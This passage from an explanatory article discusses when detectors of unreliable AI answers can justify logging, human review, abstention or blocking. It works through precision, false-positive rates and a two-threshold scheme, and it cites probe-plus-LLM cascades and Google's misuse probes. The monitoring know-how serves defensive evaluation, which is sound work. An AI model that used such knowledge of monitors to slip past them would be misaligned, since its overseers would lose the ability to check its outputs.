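A precision of 27% can be good enough for one use of a detector and much too low for another. If people review the 670 flagged answers from the opening example, they find 180 errors, whereas 670 answers chosen at random would contain about 13. If the operator blocks the flagged answers instead, users lose 2.7 good answers for every bad one blocked.

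| Action | Effect of a false alarm | Evidence needed first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logging | An unnecessary entry in a record | Better ranking than simpler methods on the model's own answers |
| Human review | Wasted staff time | Precision at the expected base rate, and enough reviewers |
| Abstention | The user loses a good answer, but knows it and can ask elsewhere | A measured false-positive rate for each task, including held-out tasks |
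| Blocking | The user loses a good answer and perhaps access to the service | All of the above, a very low false-positive rate, and a second check |

If scores are Gaussian, an answer that barely crosses the threshold in the example has about a 3% chance of being unreliable, although the average for flagged answers is 27%. Two thresholds can therefore work better than one. The upper threshold would block only answers that are more likely to be wrong than right, stopping 111 of the 200 errors and about 26 good answers. The other 533 flagged answers, of which 69 are wrong, could go to reviewers. The upper threshold has a false-positive rate of about 0.26%, so certifying it would take at least 1,150 labelled acceptable answers.

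Kramár and colleagues used the same arrangement with a language model as the reviewer. Their probe decided the clear cases and sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or Gemini alone, though with wide error bars. They also report a combination that beat Gemini alone at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. Their findings informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in Gemini. Those probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, so a detector of wrong answers would still need to be tested on its own data.
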